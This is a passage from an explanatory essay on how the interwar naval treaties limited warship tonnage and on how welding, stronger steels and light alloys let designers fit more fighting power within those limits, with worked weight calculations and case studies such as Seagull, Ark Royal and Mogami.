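# Weight-saving warship technology under the interwar naval treaties, and how fast it eroded tonnage as a measure of fighting power

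## What did the naval treaties count, and what was a saved ton worth?

In three interwar treaties, signed at Washington in 1922 and at London in 1930 and 1936, the main naval powers limited their warships and fleets. Most of the limits were in tons of ship's weight, but the treaties also limited the calibre of guns, which is the width of the bore. The treaties used weight as a measure of fighting power because a heavier ship can carry more guns and thicker armour. But most of a warship's weight is in its hull and engines, and a navy that built those lighter could add guns or armour within the same limit. Partly for this reason, shipbuilders replaced rivets with welds, used stronger steels and aluminium, and tried high-pressure steam and diesel engines.

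The treaties came out of the naval race that followed the First World War. The United States was planning a fleet larger than Britain's, Japan was building towards eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, and Britain could not afford to outbuild either, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) gives money as the main reason the powers negotiated. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, called a conference in November 1921, and the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Germany did not take part because the peace treaty of 1919 had already disarmed it.

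### The limits

The British Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) sorted warships into three groups. The first was capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), which it defined as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. The second was aircraft carriers. The third was everything else, from cruisers (fast ships for scouting and guarding trade) down to the smallest craft, all limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, subdivided the third group. The 1936 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, lowered several of the limits.

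| Type of ship | Washington 1922 | London 1930 | London 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | No new keels 1931–36 (some exceptions for France and Italy) | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if any Washington power held out) |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons (two ships up to 33,000), 8-inch guns | 6.1-inch guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
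| Cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Same ceiling, but separate totals for guns above and below 6.1 inches | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns, until 1943 |
| Destroyer | No separate limit | 1,850 tons, 5.1-inch guns | No separate limit |
| Submarine | No separate limit | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns (three larger boats for each power) | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

The first two treaties also capped total fleet tonnage, though Washington did so only for capital ships and carriers. Hughes had wanted totals for the smaller types as well, but the British thought they needed 70 cruisers to police the empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese would accept, and the conference dropped the idea. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for these types among themselves. According to Naval Gazing, the 10,000-ton limit for a single cruiser came from a British class already afloat,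 the Hawkins.

| Fleet total, in tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | – | – |
| Cruisers with smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | – | – |
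| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | – | – |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | – | – |

Under a clause of the 1930 treaty, the United States could give up any of its last three 8-inch cruisers, each counted as 10,000 tons of its allowance, and build 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers for each one it gave up. The oddly precise figure looks like the result of bargaining, but the negotiators plainly did not think a ton of one kind of cruiser equalled a ton of the other.

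The 1936 treaty set no limits on total fleet tonnage. In his statement on the treaty, Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, called this omission regrettable but unavoidable (Davis (1936)). Japan and Italy had not signed. The treaty kept limits on individual ships, including a ban until 1943 on new capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons, which ruled out anything halfway between a cruiser and a battleship.

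A separate rule, Article 190 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919), limited Germany's replacements for its old armoured ships to 10,000 tons and its light cruisers to 6,000. The article set no limit on gun calibre, so the German navy could put 11-inch guns on the Deutschland class.

### What went on the scale

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. This weight falls at sea as the ship uses up fuel and stores, so a limit in tons has to specify what the ship is carrying when it is measured. The Washington treaty defined standard displacement as that of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with all its ammunition, provisions, drinking water and war stores, but "without fuel or reserve feed water" (spare fresh water to replace what the boilers lose). Both London treaties kept this definition for surface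 ships. The ton was the long ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg), so a treaty ton is one long ton of standard displacement.

No ship ever went to sea in that state. The treaty could instead have counted a fixed part of the fuel, as the US Navy did in its own "normal displacement", which included two-thirds of the fuel and stores, according to the Navy's 1929 ship data on Shipscribe. At Washington, the American delegates objected to any such measure because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more oil than, for example, an Italian ship that would never leave the Mediterranean. If oil counted, an American ship would have had to carry fewer guns or less armour for every extra mile of range. The negotiators compromised by leaving fuel out.

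A fully loaded warship weighed much more than its standard displacement. By Navypedia's figures, the Kent class, Britain's first cruisers under the 10,000-ton limit, had a standard displacement of 9,750 to 9,870 tons but weighed 13,400 to 13,540 tons fully loaded, some 37 per cent more than the treaty counted. Oil alone came to between 3,200 and 3,400 tons.

The definition was also imprecise. Ships already in service kept whatever tonnage their own navy had given them, so the lists of 1922 mixed several national measures. Deciding which stores a navy "intended" to carry in war required judgement. And the treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons of bulges and deck armour to existing capital ships, as protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States stretched this allowance to cover Lexington and Saratoga, two battlecruisers it was converting into carriers. Naval Gazing reports that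 they were officially listed at 33,000 tons but displaced 36,000.

### How a ship's weight divides up

Designers divide a ship's weight into groups: hull, machinery, armour, armament and equipment. Armour and armament together make up the military load. The table below gives the weight groups for an American design study of a large scout cruiser, from the Navy's 1911–1925 design book, as listed by Warshipsresearch (2022). The ship was to make 35 knots and carry two 14-inch guns, nine 5-inch guns and an 8-inch armour belt. The last column leaves out fuel and reserve feed water, which brings the figures close to standard displacement.

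| Weight group | Tons | Share of normal displacement (20,500 tons) | Share without fuel and feed water (18,204 tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and fittings | 9,627 | 47% | 53% |
| Machinery | 4,560 | 22% | 25% |
| Armour | 2,036 | 10% | 11% |
| Guns and ammunition | 690 | 3% | 4% |
| Equipment and stores | 615 | 3% | 3% |
| Reserve feed water | 951 | 5% | – |
| Fuel, two-thirds full | 1,345 | 7% | – |
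| Unassigned | 676 | 3% | 4% |

This ship existed only on paper and was twice the size of a treaty cruiser. Engines also became lighter for their power over the following decade, so machinery probably took a smaller share of a Kent than the 25 per cent shown here. But hull and machinery also took most of the weight in a smaller design. Warshipsresearch's *Design of an American scout cruiser dated April 1915* (2024) describes a 35-knot ship of 13,750 tons with ten 6-inch guns, in which hull and machinery make up 71 per cent of normal displacement and armour 6 per cent.

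### The designer's multiplier

Suppose a navy adds one ton of armour to a new design without losing speed or strength. The ship needs a little more hull to float the armour and a little more power to push it. The extra hull and engines also add weight, which requires still more hull and power, in ever smaller steps.

If the hull takes a fixed share h of the displacement W, and machinery a fixed share m, then everything else (call it the load, L) has to fit into what remains:

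W = hW + mW + L, and so W = L / (1 − h − m).

Each ton added to L raises W by 1 / (1 − h − m) tons. If the hull makes up half the ship's weight (h = 0.5) and the machinery a fifth (m = 0.2), the multiplier is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Adding up the chain of small steps gives the same result, since 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … is also about 3.3.

Designers of the time used figures of this size. An article on riveting and welding in the February 1937 Proceedings of the U.S. Naval Institute estimated that, to keep a ship's military qualities the same, displacement had to grow by "two to four times" any increase in hull weight, depending on the type of ship. The writer wanted more riveting, although this estimate counted against it. In the formula, two to four corresponds to a hull and machinery share of 50 to 75 per cent. The smaller American study gives 3.5 and the larger one 3.2 on normal displacement,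 with fuel treated as a fixed load. Without fuel and feed water, which is closer to how the treaties counted, the larger study gives 4.5.

That last number is probably too high, because the formula overstates how much machinery weight grows with the ship. By the usual rule of thumb, the power needed for a given speed grows with the two-thirds power of displacement, so a ship 10 per cent heavier needs only 6 or 7 per cent more power. Counting two-thirds of the machinery share lowers 4.5 to 3.3. The hull needs a correction in the other direction, because a longer hull must resist greater bending, so its weight grows somewhat faster than the ship's as a whole.

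Two real designs allow a rough check. In April 1915 the US Navy drew up a set of eleven scout cruiser designs to compare the trade-offs between guns, armour and speed. The Naval Historical Center's *Preliminary Design No.125 for a Scout Cruiser ... April 1915* describes a 35-knot ship with four 14-inch guns and 1,085 tons of armour. It displaced 19,500 tons, 9,000 more than design No. 112. If the heavier guns and their ammunition added between 700 and 1,500 tons, a guess based on the 690-ton battery in the table above, each ton of extra load added between 3.5 and 5 tons to the ship's displacement.

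### A saved ton under a fixed ceiling

Under a treaty the ship could not grow, so each ton that the builders saved on the hull became available for guns or armour. This exchange was only one for one, without the multiplier of three or four, but the hull and machinery were much heavier than the military load, so saving a small percentage of their weight allowed a large percentage increase in that load.

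Suppose two imaginary cruisers each displace exactly 10,000 treaty tons. Cruiser A has the proportions of the American study, with 5,300 tons of hull, 2,500 of machinery, 700 of equipment and other items, and 1,500 of military load. Cruiser B has lighter machinery and a somewhat lighter hull, which probably makes it closer to the ships navies built in the 1920s. It has 5,000 tons of hull, 2,000 of machinery, 700 of equipment and other items, and 2,300 of military load.

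| Saving in hull and machinery | Cruiser A: tons freed | Gain in military load | Cruiser B: tons freed | Gain in military load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 156 | 10% | 140 | 6% |
| 5% | 390 | 26% | 350 | 15% |
| 10% | 780 | 52% | 700 | 30% |

The 350 tons in the middle row would add an inch of steel to a deck about 300 feet long and 60 feet wide. The deck over a Kent's machinery was 32 mm thick, roughly an inch and a quarter.

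The multiplier also applies when converting the improved ship's tonnage into old tons. With the old building methods, a navy would have needed a cruiser of nearly 11,200 tons to carry another 350 tons of load at the same speed. The lighter ship still counted as 10,000. A 5 per cent saving in hull and machinery therefore made each treaty ton of cruiser B worth about 1.12 old tons, and each ton of cruiser A about 1.18. These are upper-end values because, as before, the formula overstates how fast machinery grows.

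### Where the saved weight could go

The Washington treaty limited gun calibre for every type of ship, so designers could not use saved weight to fit guns above the limit. Without those limits they would often have chosen a bigger gun, because shell weight rises with roughly the cube of the calibre, and an 11-inch shell weighs some 2.6 times as much as an 8-inch one. A cruiser with guns larger than 8 inches would have counted as a capital ship under the treaty. Designers instead used the saved weight for more guns of the permitted size, or for armour or speed.

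American sketches for the first treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, show how little weight designers had to spare. Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A" ... November 16, 1923* has twelve 8-inch guns, a speed of 34 knots and no armour except light plating on the conning tower, the protected post from which officers steered in action, yet it still proved too heavy. Fourteen months later, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 5 ... January 23, 1925* kept the twelve guns and added light armour, but was 20 feet shorter and a knot slower. Power rises with about the cube of speed, so one knot less at that speed saves close to 9 per cent of the power. On 2,000 to 2,500 tons of machinery, that comes to perhaps 170 to 215 tons. Lighter engines could have freed enough weight for the same armour without reducing the speed.

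Under the fleet totals of 1930, a navy could also use saved weight to build more ships. This suited Britain, which wanted many cruisers. It had asked for 70 at Washington, but its two cruiser allowances totalled 339,000 tons, enough for 70 ships of only about 4,800 tons each. If builders cut 5 per cent from the weight of cruiser B's hull and machinery and kept its guns, armour and speed, the ship would shrink to about 9,000 tons, and a navy could build ten new ships within the tonnage of nine old ones.

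Saving fuel freed almost no tonnage under this count. If a Kent's engines had burned a tenth less oil, the ship could have covered the same distance with 320 to 340 tons less on board, but its standard displacement would not have changed. The same weight taken out of the boilers would have gone to the military load. Fuel did add to standard displacement indirectly, since a ship with 3,000 tons of oil needs the hull to hold it and the power to push it, and both of those counted. That is why Naval Gazing judges that the long-range American ship remained somewhat weaker than its Italian counterpart even after the compromise. Engine designers therefore had more reason to save machinery weight than fuel. A lighter plant freed tons for the guns at once, while a heavier plant that burned less oil left less weight for guns or armour and improved only the ship's range.

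## How much weight did electric welding save?

The hull was the heaviest weight group in a warship, and shipyards still riveted nearly all of it when the powers signed the Washington treaty. To make a riveted joint, a gang heats a steel pin red hot, pushes it through matching holes in two overlapping plates and hammers the end into a second head. In electric arc welding, a current jumps between the plates and a metal rod, the electrode. The heat melts the rod and the edges of the plates, which fuse as they cool.

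Welding saved about 10 per cent of the weight of the hull's steel structure, according to the best measurement, which comes from two British minesweepers. Most treaty warships saved less, because their builders welded only parts of the hull.

### Why a riveted joint is heavy

A ship's outer skin consists of long rows of steel plates. Where two rows meet, riveted plates overlap, so the steel is doubled along the whole seam. Where plates meet end to end, the builder can rivet a separate steel strip, called a butt strap, across the joint. Frames and stiffeners stand at right angles to the plating, and each needs a flange flat against the plate to take the rivets.

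A welded butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge, needs no overlap, strap or holes. A rough calculation for a riveted shell plate, using plausible dimensions rather than those of a particular ship, shows how much steel this saves. The plate is 20 feet long, 5 feet wide and half an inch thick, and each overlap is about 4½ inches wide to fit two rows of ¾-inch rivets. A butt strap is twice as wide because it takes two rows on each side of the gap. Neighbouring plates share their joints, so each plate accounts for one seam and one butt.

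| Part | Riveted (lb) | Welded (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, 20 ft × 5 ft | 2,040 | 2,040 |
| Overlap along one seam, 20 ft × 4½ in | 153 | – |
| Butt strap, 5 ft × 9 in | 77 | – |
| Heads of about 240 rivets | 24 | – |
| Weld metal standing above the plate surface | – | 5 |
| Total | 2,294 | 2,045 |

Welding saves 249 pounds here, or 11 per cent of the riveted weight.

The saving on a stiffener can be larger. A common riveted type was the Z-bar, which has one flange against the plate, an upright web and a second flange at the top. A Z-bar with a web 6 inches deep, flanges 3 inches wide and steel ⅜ inch thick weighs about 14.3 pounds per foot. A welder can join the web directly to the plate, so the lower flange is unnecessary. Without it, the bar weighs 11 pounds per foot, 23 per cent less. Brown's *Early Welding for the Royal Navy* describes this change in British submarines of the Second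 World War, which went from Z-bars to welded T-bars. The weight saved helped make the hull plating an eighth of an inch thicker, and the boats could dive 50 feet deeper.

Rivets also weaken the plate, because a plate under tension tears most easily along a row of holes. Holes ¾ inch wide, spaced every 3 inches, remove a quarter of the steel across the joint. To give that joint the full strength of a half-inch plate, the designer would need plates two-thirds of an inch thick. Brooksbank, who worked for a firm that sold welding equipment, points out in *Arc Welding in the Construction and Repair of Ships* that a butt weld that goes right through the plate has at least the plate's cross-section. A welded ship could therefore also use thinner plates in principle, but designers could take only part of this second saving. The frames need welding too, because the rivets that fasten them pierce the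 plating every few feet. Thin plates also buckle when waves bend the hull and compress the deck or the bottom.

Some early welded structures still had overlapping plates. In tests that began in August 1917, Portsmouth Dockyard made a 20-foot length of anti-torpedo bulge with welded lap joints, using a few widely spaced rivets to hold the plates in place for the welder. Fullagar, a coaster launched in 1920 and the first all-welded British ship, also had lapped seams. It proved very strong. When it ran aground in 1924, the rocks pushed up 1,500 square feet of its bottom by as much as 11 inches, but the hull stayed watertight and repairers straightened it with jacks. A welded lap still has a strip of double plate, however, so Fullagar kept much of the weight that welding could have removed.

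### Seagull and Leda

In 1936 the Royal Navy decided to build a welded minesweeper, Seagull, and a riveted one, Leda, side by side and compare their weight and cost. Commercial yards were reluctant to weld such thin plating, so the navy gave the job to its own dockyard at Devonport. The dockyard laid Seagull's keel on 15 February 1937 and launched the ship on 28 October.

| | Seagull | Leda |
|---|---|---|
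| Shell joints | Flush butt welds | Riveted laps |
| Main direction of framing | Along the ship | Across the ship |
| Bulkheads | Welded | Welded |
| Weight of structure | 313 tons at launch | About 348 tons, if Seagull saved 10% |
| Time to build the structure | Slightly longer | Slightly shorter |
| Cost of water testing | 45% lower | – |

The 10 per cent figure comes from A. Nicholls, the dockyard's constructive manager, who presented the results to the Institution of Naval Architects in 1939. In Brown's account of that paper, Seagull's structure was also cheaper than Leda's. A large part of the difference in cost came from water testing, in which the yard fills compartments with water to look for leaks. Welding a joint also seals it, while a riveted joint needs a worker to hammer the plate edges tight.

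Seagull's commanding officer, T. W. Marsh, said that the ship floated 3 inches higher than its riveted sisters, which gives an independent check on the weight saved. A hull about 230 feet long and 33 feet wide sinks by about an inch for every 13 or 14 tons added, so 3 inches means roughly 40 tons. A 10 per cent saving on the structure would be 35 tons. Welding therefore cut the ship's standard displacement, a little over 800 tons, by about 4 per cent.

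Two things narrowed the weight gap between the ships. Leda had welded bulkheads, and the navy had already ordered Seagull's steel as if for a riveted vessel, so the designer, R. Baker, was not free to choose the lightest plates and bars. Nicholls expected a welded ship without this constraint to save more than 10 per cent.

The difference in framing probably had the opposite effect, making the saving from welding look larger than it was. Lengthwise frames help carry the bending load and stop the plates from buckling, while crosswise frames do little of either. Some of Seagull's advantage may therefore have come from the new layout, which a riveted ship could also have used. To separate the two effects, the navy would have needed a third minesweeper, riveted but with lengthwise frames. The errors partly cancel, and 10 per cent is a reasonable central figure for a small ship.

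The cost result is weaker. Nicholls compared direct labour costs without overheads, and left out the dockyard's school for welders. Seagull was also built with unusual care. Devonport selected and trained both welders and supervisors, and kept records of each welder's performance. On average only 20 welders were at work, with a peak of 41. They built sections of the double bottom upside down so that they could look down at the joint as they worked, the position that gives the best welds.

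### Larger warships

The savings for large welded ships are designers' estimates, because no navy built a riveted twin for comparison. The best-documented estimate is for the aircraft carrier Ark Royal. Its designer worked to 22,000 tons, hoping the 1936 treaty would adopt that figure, which left little weight to spare. The builder, Cammell Laird, welded some 65 per cent of the structure, including the bulkheads, the decks, the upper part of the shell and all of the first 100 feet. Brown puts the saving at about 500 tons, or half the weight of the ship's armament.

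The 500-ton saving is 2.3 per cent of 22,000 tons. If the steel structure made up 40 to 50 per cent of the ship's weight, which is a guess, the welded parts weighed between 5,700 and 7,200 tons. The saving on those parts would then be 6.5 to 8 per cent of their riveted weight, somewhat below Seagull's.

British cruiser builders had also adopted welding, but more gradually. By 1931 Cammell Laird was welding the main transverse bulkheads of Achilles. Chatham Dockyard went further with Arethusa, under construction in 1933. It welded the shell and main deck of the first 80 feet, the other decks throughout, the superstructure, the bulkheads and the framing of the double bottom. It still riveted the shell and main deck amidships, where waves bend a hull hardest, because designers did not yet trust welds in D steel, the high-tensile steel used in British warships.

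C. E. Sherwin, one of the two constructors in charge of the welding at Chatham, said that yards could weld D steel. Lillicrap, who headed cruiser design, replied that some welds had succeeded but too many had failed without explanation.

The gain for a treaty cruiser therefore depended on how much of it the yard welded. Cruiser B, the imaginary 10,000-ton ship described earlier, has a 5,000-ton hull. Suppose 70 per cent of that hull is steel structure and the rest is fittings. Welding all of the structure at Seagull's rate would free 350 tons and raise the military load by 15 per cent. Welding half of it would free 175 tons, raise the load by about 8 per cent, and make each treaty ton worth roughly 1.06 old tons. Ark Royal's saving of 2.3 per cent would be 230 tons on a 10,000-ton ship. Brown suspects that uneven use of welding explains much of the unusually wide spread in the completed weights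 of the Leander and Arethusa classes.

The largest saving on record is about 15 per cent, Brown's figure for the Japanese submarine depot ship Taigei, built with an all-welded hull in 1933. Nicholls thought a free design could save more weight than Seagull did, which makes the figure believable, but there was no riveted Taigei for comparison. The Dutch cruiser De Ruyter, built between 1933 and 1936, was also all-welded, apparently without trouble, and the Germans welded about 90 per cent of the structure of the Deutschland class. By the mid-1930s, a navy willing to take the risk could thus weld nearly a whole cruiser.

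### Shrinkage and cracks

The risk began with shrinkage as the weld cooled. Mild steel can stretch by only about one part in 800 before it yields, or stretches permanently. It shrinks by that same amount when it cools by about 100 °C, and weld metal cools from roughly 1,500 °C. The cold plate on either side keeps the weld from shrinking freely, so the weld is left under tension close to its yield point before the ship goes to sea.

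Thin plates relieve some of this tension by bending out of shape. At Devonport the builders expected a bulkhead to shrink by half an inch in 30 feet, and allowed for it. Seagull came out only a quarter of an inch short, though the forward end of the keel had lifted by 1¾ inches. On Ark Royal the overall shape also held, but plates bowed between their stiffeners and were expensive to straighten. Clamping the plates can keep them flat, but it leaves more of the stress in the joint.

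Locked-in stress matters most when a crack starts, for example at a flawed weld or the sharp corner of a hatch. In a riveted hull, the crack usually stops at the edge of the plate, because the next plate is a separate piece of steel. A welded hull is continuous, so the crack can spread from one plate to the next.

The worst cases came during the Second World War. American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships, which were welded cargo ships, and about 1,000 of them had structural problems, most of them minor. Brown blames poor design of details and bad supervision. Some yards paid welders by the number of electrodes they used, and a few welders filled joints with whole rods and covered them with a thin layer of weld metal. Yoshiki, in *The Systematization of Technology on Large Oil Tanker in Japan since 1945*, attributes the problems more to the steel, which cracked too easily from a notch, especially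 in the cold.

A designer could use a few riveted seams to guard against a running crack, the worst kind of failure, and still keep nearly all the weight that welding saved. Japanese yards kept such seams in the shells and decks of their tankers until about 1963 or 1964. By the figures in the table above, four of these seams, each 400 feet long in half-inch plate, would add only 6 tons.

### Mogami

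Japan had been bolder with the cruiser Mogami and its sisters, building their hulls from high-tensile DS steel and welding them almost entirely. Mogami cracked on trials, and according to Navypedia, its hull lost its shape in even slightly rough water. After repairs, Mogami and its sister Mikuma sailed into a typhoon east of northern Japan on 26 September 1935, and both suffered serious hull damage. The navy suspended work on the other two ships of the class, Suzuya and Kumano.

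Shipyard workers then removed all of Mogami's shell plating and replaced it with riveted DS steel amidships and welded mild steel at the ends. This choice suggests that the problem came from welding the stronger DS steel amidships, where the load was greatest, since the navy still trusted welded mild steel and riveted DS steel. Both changes put weight back into the ship.

Welding distortion and workmanship may have contributed to the problem, as well as the steel. A chart from December 1935 in the University of Tokyo's archive, *最上 船首部溶接歪ニヨル応力計算(進水直前)* (1935), shows the calculated stresses from welding distortion in Mogami's bow just before launch. An American technical mission, quoted in *Japanese Research and Development*, found Japanese welding equipment and workmanship poor and years behind those of Britain and the United States, but it was describing the end of the war, ten years later.

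Mogami's hull was probably also too light, regardless of how it was joined. The 1936 redesign strengthened its lengthwise members as well as replacing most of the heavily loaded welds. The Association for the Study of Failure's *The 4th Fleet incident* likewise concludes that welding did not directly cause the fleet's damage in the typhoon, although the investigation found that welded hulls were weaker. Mogami's designers therefore saved some of the weight by making the hull weaker than it needed to be, so the saving can't all be credited to welding.

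### The American case for rivets

In February 1937, the month Devonport laid Seagull's keel, the article on riveting and welding in the U.S. Naval Institute's Proceedings called for a partial return to rivets. The writer argued that the treaties were coming to an end, and with them the need to save weight above all else. The writer would have kept welding for pipes, fittings, foundations and oil-tight joints, but preferred rivets for the hull plating and framing. The writer also wished that someone would build two sister ships at once, one welded and one riveted, to settle the questions of time and cost, and Seagull and Leda came close to providing that test.

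The writer recalled that American yards had finished riveted destroyer hulls in thirty days during the First World War, and thought six months optimistic for a welded one. Each weld has to cool and shrink before the next part will fit, so the welding sequence delays the other trades. Seagull took only slightly longer to build than Leda. Yards organised for welding later built the wartime Liberty ships in an average of 41 days, so much of the delay the writer saw probably came from welding in yards laid out for riveting.

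The argument that welding cost more was stronger. A riveting gang cost more than a welder but finished about twice the length of joint in a day. Welded ships also needed more shipfitters, who were highly paid, and fumes from galvanised plates slowed everyone nearby. Seagull's lower cost is some evidence against this, subject to the omissions already described. But Ark Royal's builders found welding slightly more expensive than riveting, even after savings on plate preparation and water testing. Sherwin reported that a ton of welded work at Chatham cost about as much as a ton of riveted work, and Lillicrap concluded that a welded ship should cost less because it weighed less. This suggests that the two methods cost about the same in the 1930s.

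The writer also expected a riveted hull to move through the water slightly more easily, because welding left hollows and bulges in thin plates. Marsh reported that Seagull was in fact faster than its riveted sisters and burned much less fuel, which he attributed to the flush shell and the lighter hull. It also vibrated less and had none of their small leaks. This was a captain's account and not a measured trial, but Seagull was the kind of thinly plated ship in which the writer thought welding looked worst.

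The objection about strength had more force. The writer granted that a good weld is closer in strength to unbroken plate than a riveted joint is, but doubted that it would withstand a sudden blow, and noted that nobody could calculate the locked-in stresses with confidence. Seagull spent much of the war in the Arctic with no reported hull trouble, but this is weak evidence about large ships, whose thicker plates are more prone to brittle cracking. For the Arctic convoys, the Royal Navy preferred its own riveted escort carriers to better-equipped American welded ones, because the American ships had cracked in extreme cold. The doubt about sudden blows also had some support. When the navy tested a full-size copy of Ark Royal's torpedo protection, the welded inner bulkhead seems to have failed badly, too late to change the ship. After a torpedo sank Ark Royal in 1941, Stanley Goodall, the navy's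 chief designer, feared that this bulkhead was to blame, and was relieved to learn that it was not.

The proposal failed on weight. The writer suggested that extra rivets might add too little to require a larger ship, and asked for accurate figures. Leda, with riveted skin and frames and welded bulkheads, was close to the kind of ship the article recommended, and its structure weighed about 35 tons more than Seagull's. The writer's own rule was that displacement must grow by two to four times any increase in hull weight. A riveted ship with the same military qualities would therefore need another 70 to 140 tons, an increase of 9 to 17 per cent for a roughly 800-ton vessel. After the treaties ended, a heavier hull still made a ship slower. In May 1944, when the shipbuilder Sir John Thornycroft complained about welding in destroyers, Goodall replied that a yard that stuck to rivets, or even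 to half-welded hulls, was finished as a builder of light, fast ships.

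## How much did stronger steels and light alloys save?

Welding saved weight at the joints between plates. Designers could also use stronger steel to make the plates thinner, or replace steel with aluminium or magnesium alloys. According to Brown, the Royal Navy looked to high-tensile steel and aluminium to save weight in the 1920s, when it had hardly begun to weld.

Stronger steels and light alloys both saved less weight than their properties suggest. Thin hull plates tend to buckle before they break, and stronger steel resists buckling no better than weaker steel. Light-alloy parts weighed roughly half as much as the parts they replaced, but the US Navy did not use them where failure could endanger the ship. On a 10,000-ton cruiser, the new steel of the 1920s probably saved up to 100 tons, and light alloys perhaps 75 to 180 tons. A designer could save about as much again by making one plate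 serve as both armour and hull.

### How strong the steels were

A steel's yield point is the stress (force per square inch) at which it starts to stretch permanently, and its tensile strength is the greatest stress it can bear before it breaks. The yield point matters more here because designers have to keep the stress in a hull well below it. *Mechanical Properties of Metals and Alloys* (Everhart, Lindlief and colleagues, 1943) notes that only some metals, notably mild steels, have a true yield point. For the others, testers usually report the stress that causes a small permanent stretch, often 0.1 or 0.2 per cent, so small differences between yield figures mean little.

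The table gives strengths in thousands of pounds per square inch. Most are averages from NavWeaps. The American high-tensile row gives the US Navy's specification, taken from the Canadian Bureau of Mines' *Tensile Tests on Steel for Tribal Class Destroyers* (1941).

| Steel | Yield | Tensile | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or medium steel | 35–45 | 53–68 | Most hull structure |
| Older high-tensile steel, from 1895 | 47 | 78 | Heavily loaded structure, light armour |
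| American high-tensile steel | 48–50 | 85–90 | Heavily loaded structure |
| British D steel (Ducol), Japanese DS | 55 | 89 | The same, and armour up to 2 inches |
| American special treatment steel (STS) | 75–85 | 110–125 | Armoured decks, hull structure after 1930 |
| German St 42, from 1931 | 34 | 50 | Small and medium ships |
| German St 52, from 1935 | 51 | 74 | Large ships, torpedo boats, submarines |
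| German Wotan Weich ("soft") | 68 | 92–117 | Bulkheads against torpedoes |
| German Wotan Härte ("hard") | 79 | 113–127 | Armoured decks, thinner side armour |

*Confidential Report 2G-9C* gives almost the same values for St 52 in the specification for a German submarine's pressure hull: a yield point of 51,300 and a tensile strength of 74,000.

The Scottish firm Colville developed D steel in the 1920s. The steel got its strength from silicon and manganese, avoiding most of the nickel and chromium that made armour steel expensive. The Admiralty required a tensile strength of 37 to 44 tons per square inch (83,000 to 99,000 pounds per square inch) but set no yield point. Instead, a tester loaded a sample to 17 tons per square inch, reduced the load to 4 tons and measured the sample again. The sample failed if an 8-inch length had stretched by more than 0.0004 inch. A sample that passed still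 sprang back after a load of 38,000 pounds per square inch, about where mild steel yields.

Steel quality varied a good deal between batches. In December 1941 the Bureau of Mines tested American steels that two companies had offered as substitutes for D steel. Their yield points ranged from 54,300 to 71,600 pounds per square inch. One sample failed the British test badly, while another from the same maker, with almost the same chemistry, passed. The laboratory attributed the failure to slower cooling after rolling. Designers had to allow for the worst plate a mill was likely to deliver, so they could not take advantage of the full average gain.

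D steel was about 37 per cent stronger than a typical mild steel with a yield point of 40,000 pounds per square inch. It was only 17 per cent stronger than the older high-tensile steel, which navies had been using for heavily loaded parts since the 1890s, so the smaller figure better measures what steelmakers added during the treaty years.

### One deck plate, worked both ways

A ship in waves bends like a beam. When a crest lifts the middle of the ship, the ends droop and the deck stretches. When crests lift the two ends, the middle sags and the deck is compressed. The same deck plate therefore has to withstand both tension and compression.

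The mild-steel plate in the welding example was 20 feet long, 5 feet wide and half an inch thick. If it lies in a deck with stiffeners running lengthwise every 36 inches, and the worst wave puts 8,000 pounds of pull or push on each inch of its width, the stress is 16,000 pounds per square inch, or 40 per cent of the yield point. The designer now wants to use a steel 30 per cent stronger.

Under the pull, the stronger steel can carry 20,800 pounds per square inch with the same margin, so the plate can be 0.385 inch thick and weigh 23 per cent less. Even here, a 30 per cent gain in strength saves less than 30 per cent of the weight, because the plate still needs 1 / 1.3, or 0.77, of its original thickness.

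For the push, the danger is that the plate will buckle, or bow suddenly out of its plane. A long, flat plate with hinged edges buckles at a stress of about

σ = 3.6 × E × (t / b)²,

where t is the thickness, b is the distance between stiffeners and E is the stiffness of the metal. Stiffness measures how much stress it takes to stretch a metal by a given proportion. It is about 30 million pounds per square inch for every steel in the table, from mild steel to armour, and the yield point does not appear in the formula at all.

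The half-inch plate buckles under a load of about 10,400 pounds per inch of width, above the 8,000 it has to carry. The thinner plate buckles at 4,700. The buckling load falls with the cube of the thickness, because a thinner plate buckles at a lower stress and has less metal to carry the load.

The designer could keep the half-inch plate and save no weight, or use the thinner plate and restore the original buckling load by moving the stiffeners closer together, to about 24 inches. The table assumes the 6-inch riveted Z-bar described earlier, which weighs 14.3 pounds per foot.

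| | Mild steel | Stronger steel, pull only | Stronger steel, same thickness | Stronger steel, closer stiffeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness (in) | 0.50 | 0.385 | 0.50 | 0.385 |
| Stiffener spacing (in) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 24.3 |
| Buckling load (lb per inch of width) | 10,400 | 4,700 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Weight of plate (lb) | 2,040 | 1,569 | 2,040 | 1,569 |
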